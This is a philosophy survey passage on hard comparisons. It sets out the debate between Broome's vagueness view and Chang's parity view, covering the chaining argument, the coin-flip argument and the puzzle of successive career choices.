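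Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, shows that vagueness and incommensurability can at least coexist. He adds vagueness to a formal model that already allows incommensurability. The model draws on the fitting-attitudes analysis, which explains value through the attitudes it is fitting to have. In Rabinowicz's version, as Andersson and Herlitz summarise it, one option is better than another if and only if rationality requires people to prefer it, and two options are on a par if and only if rationality permits either preference.

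The careers illustrate how vagueness might enter such an account. Suppose that at $90,000 rationality definitely permits either preference, so the careers are definitely on a par. At $110,000 it definitely permits a preference for the secure career, so the adventurous one is definitely not better. But it is vague whether rationality still permits a preference for the adventurous career, so it is vague whether the secure career is better than the adventurous one or only on a par with it. This description is consistent unless one adds the collapsing principle, so parity with vague borders is a coherent possibility. The example doesn't show that any real comparison is like this.

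### Defending vagueness without the principle

Elson rejects the collapsing principle but agrees with Broome that incommensurateness is vagueness. In his 2017 paper, he argues that everyone must accept that evaluative words can be vague anyway. For example, whether someone who gives £5 a month to charity is stingy depends on how rich she is. If all else is equal and it is vague whether she is rich, it must also be vague whether she is stingy. Since vagueness can explain the main features of hard comparisons, he thinks anyone who wants to add incomparability or parity must show what it explains that vagueness does not.

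One of those features is that hard comparisons usually involve options that are better in some ways and worse in others. Elson uses a simple model in which a holiday's score is its adventure score plus its price score multiplied by a weight, α, with cheaper trips earning higher price scores. Suppose it is vague whether α is 0.5 or 0.6. To use invented scores, if the beach in Florida gets 8 for price and 2 for adventure, its total is 6 at the lower weight and 6.8 at the higher. If the polar bears in Manitoba get 2 for price and 5.3 for adventure, their totals are 6.3 and 6.5. Manitoba is better at the lower weight and Florida at the higher one, so it is vague which is better. A trip that is more expensive and less adventurous than Florida scores lower than Florida at both weights. The model also explains why such different options are rarely definitely equal, since their scores would have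 to match at every acceptable weight.

Elson considers sport as a possible exception. If all that mattered were each competitor's rank in several events, there would be no scores to weigh, and competitors could be incommensurate without any vagueness. He replies that real competitions assign points to ranks, and that even in racing the gap between first and second place matters more than the gap between thirty-first and thirty-second. He has found no convincing example of a practice that is purely a matter of ranks, though he does not claim that none could exist.

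Giving up the collapsing principle creates a difficulty for Elson too, because he has to count Alf and Beth as incommensurate although they do not look like a typical hard comparison. He admits "a certain awkwardness", but thinks the case raises a similar problem about choice, because it is unclear whether a department may hire Beth.

A different defence would rule out hard incommensurateness directly. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *The case for comparability*, argue that every comparative expression in natural language obeys a principle they call Comparability:

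*If x and y are each at least as F as themselves, then at least one of the two is at least as F as the other.*

The opening condition excludes things to which F does not apply at all. If Comparability holds for "good", anyone who learns that the tea is not as good as the coffee can conclude that the coffee is better. Dorr and colleagues argue that Comparability is needed to explain why several patterns of inference seem plainly valid, and that exceptions to it would have absurd consequences. But their argument does not favour vagueness over ignorance, because Regan could accept Comparability as readily as Broome and say that one career is at least as good as the other even if nobody knows which.

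## Why does Chang reject vagueness, and how do she and Broome differ over choice?

Even if the collapsing principle is false, Chang still needs a positive case for parity. In *The Possibility of Parity*, she argues for it by elimination. She starts with the small-improvement argument, then uses the chaining argument to show that the two things in a hard comparison can still be comparable, and then argues that such cases are not just borderline cases of the standard relations.

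### From Talentlessi to Michelangelo

Chang supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors that begins with Michelangelo. Each one matches his predecessor except in a single respect of creativity, in which he is slightly worse. The series ends with Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so these two are comparable. The next step relies on a principle about small changes:

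*If two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable.*

The sculptor just above Talentlessi differs from him slightly and in one respect, so he is also comparable with Mozart. The same reasoning applies to each successive sculptor up to Michelangelo, so Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, although none of the three standard relations holds between them. Chang concludes that a fourth relation holds, which she calls parity.

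Chang supports the principle with an account of comparability. Two comparable things have some difference in value, which is zero if they are equal, while incomparable things have no difference at all, not even a zero one. It is hard to see how a slight loss of skill in one respect could altogether remove the difference between two comparable things.

Chang thinks the principle applies only where the relevant respects can be weighed against each other. Suppose nobody can weigh one person's well-being against another's, and the Pareto relation is the only way to rank arrangements of society. Then an arrangement in which two people have well-being of 10 and 9 is incomparable with one in which they have 9 and 10. But if the first person's level in the second arrangement rises from 9 to 10, that arrangement becomes better than the other. A small change in one respect has made the two comparable,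 so Chang leaves room for some real incomparability.

A series can also fail because a small change introduces a new value. If a lawyer's salary rises in small steps from $82,000 to $515,600, at some point the lawyer becomes very rich, which may matter in its own right. Chang replies that she needs only one series without this problem, and that the series of sculptors seems to be one.

The chaining argument resembles a sorites, an argument that uses a vague word to reach an absurd conclusion. Someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes anyone rich, so nobody with a million pounds is rich. Chang saw the resemblance but pointed out that some sound arguments have the same form. For example, 0 is a natural number, and adding 1 to a natural number always gives another. She thought she could rule out a sorites by showing that hard comparisons are not borderline cases of the standard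 relations.

Elson (2014) replies in *Heaps and Chains* that "comparable with Mozart" could be vague in another way. Suppose Raz is right, and Michelangelo is definitely incomparable with Mozart. There may still be no exact point in the series at which comparability ends. The borderline cases would then be some of the sculptors between Talentlessi and Michelangelo, not Michelangelo himself. Chang's principle would seem compelling for the same reason that "one more pound never makes anyone rich" does. If the border is sharp, the principle just denies that it exists, and the series of sculptors adds nothing to that denial. Elson does not claim to have refuted parity, or even to have proved that the argument is a sorites. To prove that it is a sorites, he would already have to know that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable.

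In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang (2022) answers that "comparable" could hardly be vague unless one of the relations that make up comparability were vague too. But Elson's picture meets this condition, since it is vague whether the borderline sculptors are worse than Mozart, so his objection seems to survive. In *Parity and Comparability*, Andersson (2016) also worries that the principle begs the question, because it leaves so little room for incomparability. Chang replies that she applies it only to a limited set of cases, and that she can only urge readers to think about such cases for themselves.

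Elson's objection is more useful to Raz than to Broome, whose quarrel with Chang turns on whether hard comparisons are vague.

### Flipping a coin for Herbert

Chang does not examine Broome's argument in her 2002 article. In a footnote she calls it ingenious and says only that it must be mistaken if her own arguments are correct. In 2022 she gave a reason to doubt that the versions of a career always form the chain Broome needs. A small change may introduce a new value, or it may upset a balance and so make the career worse overall. This limits how widely Broome's argument applies, but it hardly affects his own example, since a raise of $1,000 plainly improves the secure career.

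In 2002 Chang gave two arguments of her own against vagueness. One is about what people are inclined to judge. Herbert is a borderline case of baldness, and anyone inclined to call him bald is also inclined, to some degree, to call him not bald. The appointments committee in her earlier example is inclined to judge that the first philosopher is not more talented than the second, but not inclined to judge that she is more talented.

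Constantinescu thinks that people are in fact inclined both ways. Someone who compares Quine with Wittgenstein may lean towards Quine when she thinks about rigour and away from him when she thinks about insight. But this shows only that she is inclined to call Quine better in one respect, not better overall. Chang allows that the force of this argument may not be clear, and she puts more weight on the other one.

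In that argument, Chang imagines that Jack has to settle each case he is given by putting it on a "true" pile or a "false" pile. He knows all the relevant facts, and nothing depends on the result. When he comes to "Herbert is bald", a borderline case, he may as well flip a coin. If Jill puts Herbert on the other pile, they have no real disagreement. But Chang thinks a coin flip would be out of place for "Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo". If Jill chooses the other pile this time, they do disagree, and each can offer arguments. Even after Jack has stipulated an answer, how the two artists compare is still an open question. Chang calls this a resolutional remainder, and she argues that borderline cases never leave one.

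Chang accepts that stipulation can settle some questions about comparisons. If Jack counts fame during an artist's lifetime towards creativity and Jill does not, they could define two senses of "creative". By that standard, the comparison between Alf and Beth, who differ only in rhetorical skill, might be vague. But Chang denies that anyone can stipulate how much originality matters compared with clarity. Elson treats such exchange rates as vague, but Chang replies that working them out is an ordinary part of ethics. She regards conceptions of justice that weigh its components differently as competing theories, not as sharpenings of the word "just".

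One reply to the coin-flip argument draws on W. B. Gallie's idea that some words are "essentially contested", so that people can always argue about how to apply them. If evaluative words are like this, Jack and Jill might really disagree even about a borderline case. Chang answers that every existing account of vagueness, apart from epistemicism, seems to let people settle borderline cases arbitrarily, so anyone who makes an exception for evaluative words needs a new account. In 2022 she added that if stipulation cannot settle a case, it is unclear what we gain by calling it vague.

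In *Vague Disagreements*, Magnell (2024) denies that defenders of vagueness ever committed themselves to the view that vague cases can be settled arbitrarily. She sees no reason why vagueness can't leave a remainder or allow substantive disagreement. Supervaluation gives her some support, because it does not imply that anyone may pick a sharpening at random.

Constantinescu attributes the difference between the Herbert and Mozart cases to how much the answer matters. If Jack's boss planned to kill everyone on the "bald" pile, flipping a coin for Herbert would be monstrous, although "bald" would be as vague as before. In 1991 the British tax authorities challenged the classification of Jaffa Cakes as cakes, because chocolate-covered biscuits were taxed and cakes were not. The two sides argued the question seriously in court, but that did not make the line between cakes and biscuits any less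 vague.

Chang answers with a case in which almost nothing is at stake. A primary school teacher has to judge whether Timmy's or Tommy's finger painting is more beautiful, and the two are very different. If she arbitrarily declares Timmy's more beautiful, the question of how the paintings compare is still open, even if nobody cares about the answer. Chang also argues that this remainder is not a feeling, because a confident person may stipulate an answer without any unease and still leave the question open.

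Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, offers a harder case for Chang. Alpha is about to enter a machine that will scramble her mind and body so thoroughly that it will be indeterminate whether she is the person who comes out, Omega. She can have a holiday now if Omega does forced labour later. This bargain is fair if Omega is Alpha, but repugnant if Omega is someone else. No values conflict, and the only source of difficulty is indeterminacy, but it would be callous to decide by flipping a coin.

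Williams thinks the question stays open because Alpha has to make a groundless judgement. Someone else in her position could judge the opposite way for equally good reasons, so Alpha must regard her own method as unreliable. Chang replies that such doubts are not part of the case itself. That may be a fair criticism of Williams's explanation, but the example remains. If it really is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha, then arbitrary stipulation does not seem to settle every indeterminate question.

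Parity gives Chang a simple explanation of the remainder. If the two artists are on a par, stipulating that Mozart is more creative cannot settle how they compare, because the stipulated answer is false. A defender of vagueness can reply that stipulation does not answer the original question about Herbert either. It replaces "bald" with a more precise word, and people accept the replacement because they have no reason to insist on the old one. The teacher's finger paintings are a problem for this reply, because the defender has to explain why people would insist on "more beautiful" when so little depends on it.

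### Turning down $95,000 and accepting $85,000

Broome and Chang have neighbouring chapters in Andersson and Herlitz's volume, and both discuss a puzzle about successive choices. Broome's example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Chang's is a choice between careers in banking and interior design.

On Monday someone turns down a secure career at $95,000 and chooses an adventurous one. On Tuesday she switches to the secure career, though it now pays only $85,000. At both salaries the comparison with the adventurous career is hard, so neither choice seems wrong. Yet she ends up with a career that is definitely worse than the one she turned down on Monday, which Chang calls normative leakage.

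Broome assumes that when only the value of the options matters, it is wrong to choose one of two options if and only if the other is better. If the careers are incommensurate in the hard sense, neither choice is wrong. Broome looks for a mistake elsewhere and finds none. People's intentions tend to persist, and it may be irrational to drop one without thinking, but this person may have reconsidered. Rabinowicz would object that her preferences form a cycle, since she prefers adventure to $95,000, $85,000 to adventure, and $95,000 to $85,000. Broome replies that the usual argument against cyclic preferences is that they lead to bad outcomes like this one, so it cannot explain what went wrong. She may also have simply changed her preference overnight.

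Vagueness gives a different result. Three sharpenings, each with its own break-even salary, show why:

| Break-even salary | Choosing adventure over $95,000 | Choosing $85,000 over adventure |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | wrong | right |
| $90,000 | wrong | wrong |
| $100,000 | right | wrong |

Any break-even salary is either below $95,000, which makes Monday's choice wrong, or above $85,000, which makes Tuesday's choice wrong. At least one choice is therefore wrong on every sharpening. By supervaluation, it is definitely true that she made a mistake, though it may be indefinite which choice was wrong. Williams had argued similarly that no way of resolving the indeterminacy makes both choices acceptable.

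The argument works only if every sharpening ranks the options completely. If a sharpening left the adventurous career unranked against every secure career from $80,000 to $100,000, neither choice would be wrong under that sharpening. Broome had left this possibility open in 1997.

Broome's later retreat from the collapsing principle makes the problem more serious. In the earlier example, where the vague ranges only overlap, there is a sharpening on which neither career is better at either $118,000 or $112,000. Someone who turns down $118,000 and later accepts $112,000 makes no mistake on that sharpening, so it is not definitely true that she made one. His solution works in general only if the two ranges match.

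Broome also thinks that vagueness explains how much of a mistake each choice was. A person should be more inclined to choose adventure over $85,000 than over $95,000, and because vagueness comes in degrees, one choice can be less permissible than the other. If $95,000 was close to being definitely better than adventure, most of the fault lies in turning it down.

It does not follow that she must stick with adventure on Tuesday. In unpublished work, Elson argued that since she ought not to make both choices, she ought not to make the second once she has made the first. Broome replies with a case like this one. Suppose the secure career is definitely better than adventure at both $130,000 and $125,000. Someone who foolishly turns down $130,000 should certainly accept $125,000 the next day. Broome therefore allows people to change their minds, but he thinks someone who does so at a cost has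 made a mistake somewhere.

### Is there any mistake to explain?

Chang thinks that a hard choice need not have a correct answer. She imagines an "Easy World", where everyone can immediately see which of two options is better or that they are equal. There would always be a correct answer about which career to take or whom to marry, and people would only have to follow it. If the answers were hard to find, people would have to work for them, but they would still only be discovering what they ought to do. Chang thinks that hard comparisons let people decide this for themselves, and change direction later even if they lose something by it.

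When two options are on a par, Chang thinks that a person may *commit* to one of them or *drift* into it. She commits by putting herself behind some feature of an option, which creates a new reason to choose it. On Tuesday, for example, she might commit to the security of a regular income, and this could make the secure career at $85,000 better for her than adventure. She drifts if she chooses an option for reasons that already exist, without committing to it. Commitment can also prevent leakage, because if she had committed to adventure on Monday, adventure might now be better for her than either secure career.

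Chang seems to have become more permissive about such sequences. Williams quotes a 2005 article in which she argued from a similar example that earlier choices must constrain what a person may choose later. In 2022 she holds that a commitment can constrain later choices, but that leakage is often rational. She limits this by requiring the options to be on a par. With the earlier invented figures, where the middle zone ran from $75,000 to $100,000, someone could still lose up to $25,000 a year through a series of rational choices.

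Broome regards commitments as "only a partial solution" to the puzzle, because a person has to weigh the values she creates against each other and against her other values, and these comparisons can be hard too. Only total commitment to a single value would rule this out. He therefore asks readers to imagine that she has already made all her commitments and the careers are still incommensurate. Since Chang allows drifting, she has to accept that such a person may do nothing wrong. Broome counts this as a failure to solve the puzzle, but Chang considers it the right result.

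The Easy World thought experiment does not clearly favour parity. On the vagueness view, the person also has no definite answer about which career to choose on Monday, so she still has something to decide. But Broome denies that she can decide one way on Monday and the other way on Tuesday, at a loss, without making a mistake. Chang objects that even if he can spread the fault over both choices, he still finds fault where there is none. Neither has an argument that would persuade someone who does not already share their judgement about the sequence.

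Chang ends her chapter by inviting defenders of vagueness to accept parity. She thinks they already agree with her that hard comparisons are not cases of incomparability, and that they also find it implausible that one option is always at least as good as the other without our knowing which. She suspects many of them settled on vagueness because it was the only explanation left. To accept parity, they would have to question the assumption that there are only three relations, and stop expecting values to behave like length or weight.

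Broome reached his view differently, by arguing from comparatives in general, including "redder than". Chang suggests in an endnote that two patches of colour might also be on a par in redness, but she calls this controversial and leaves it aside.
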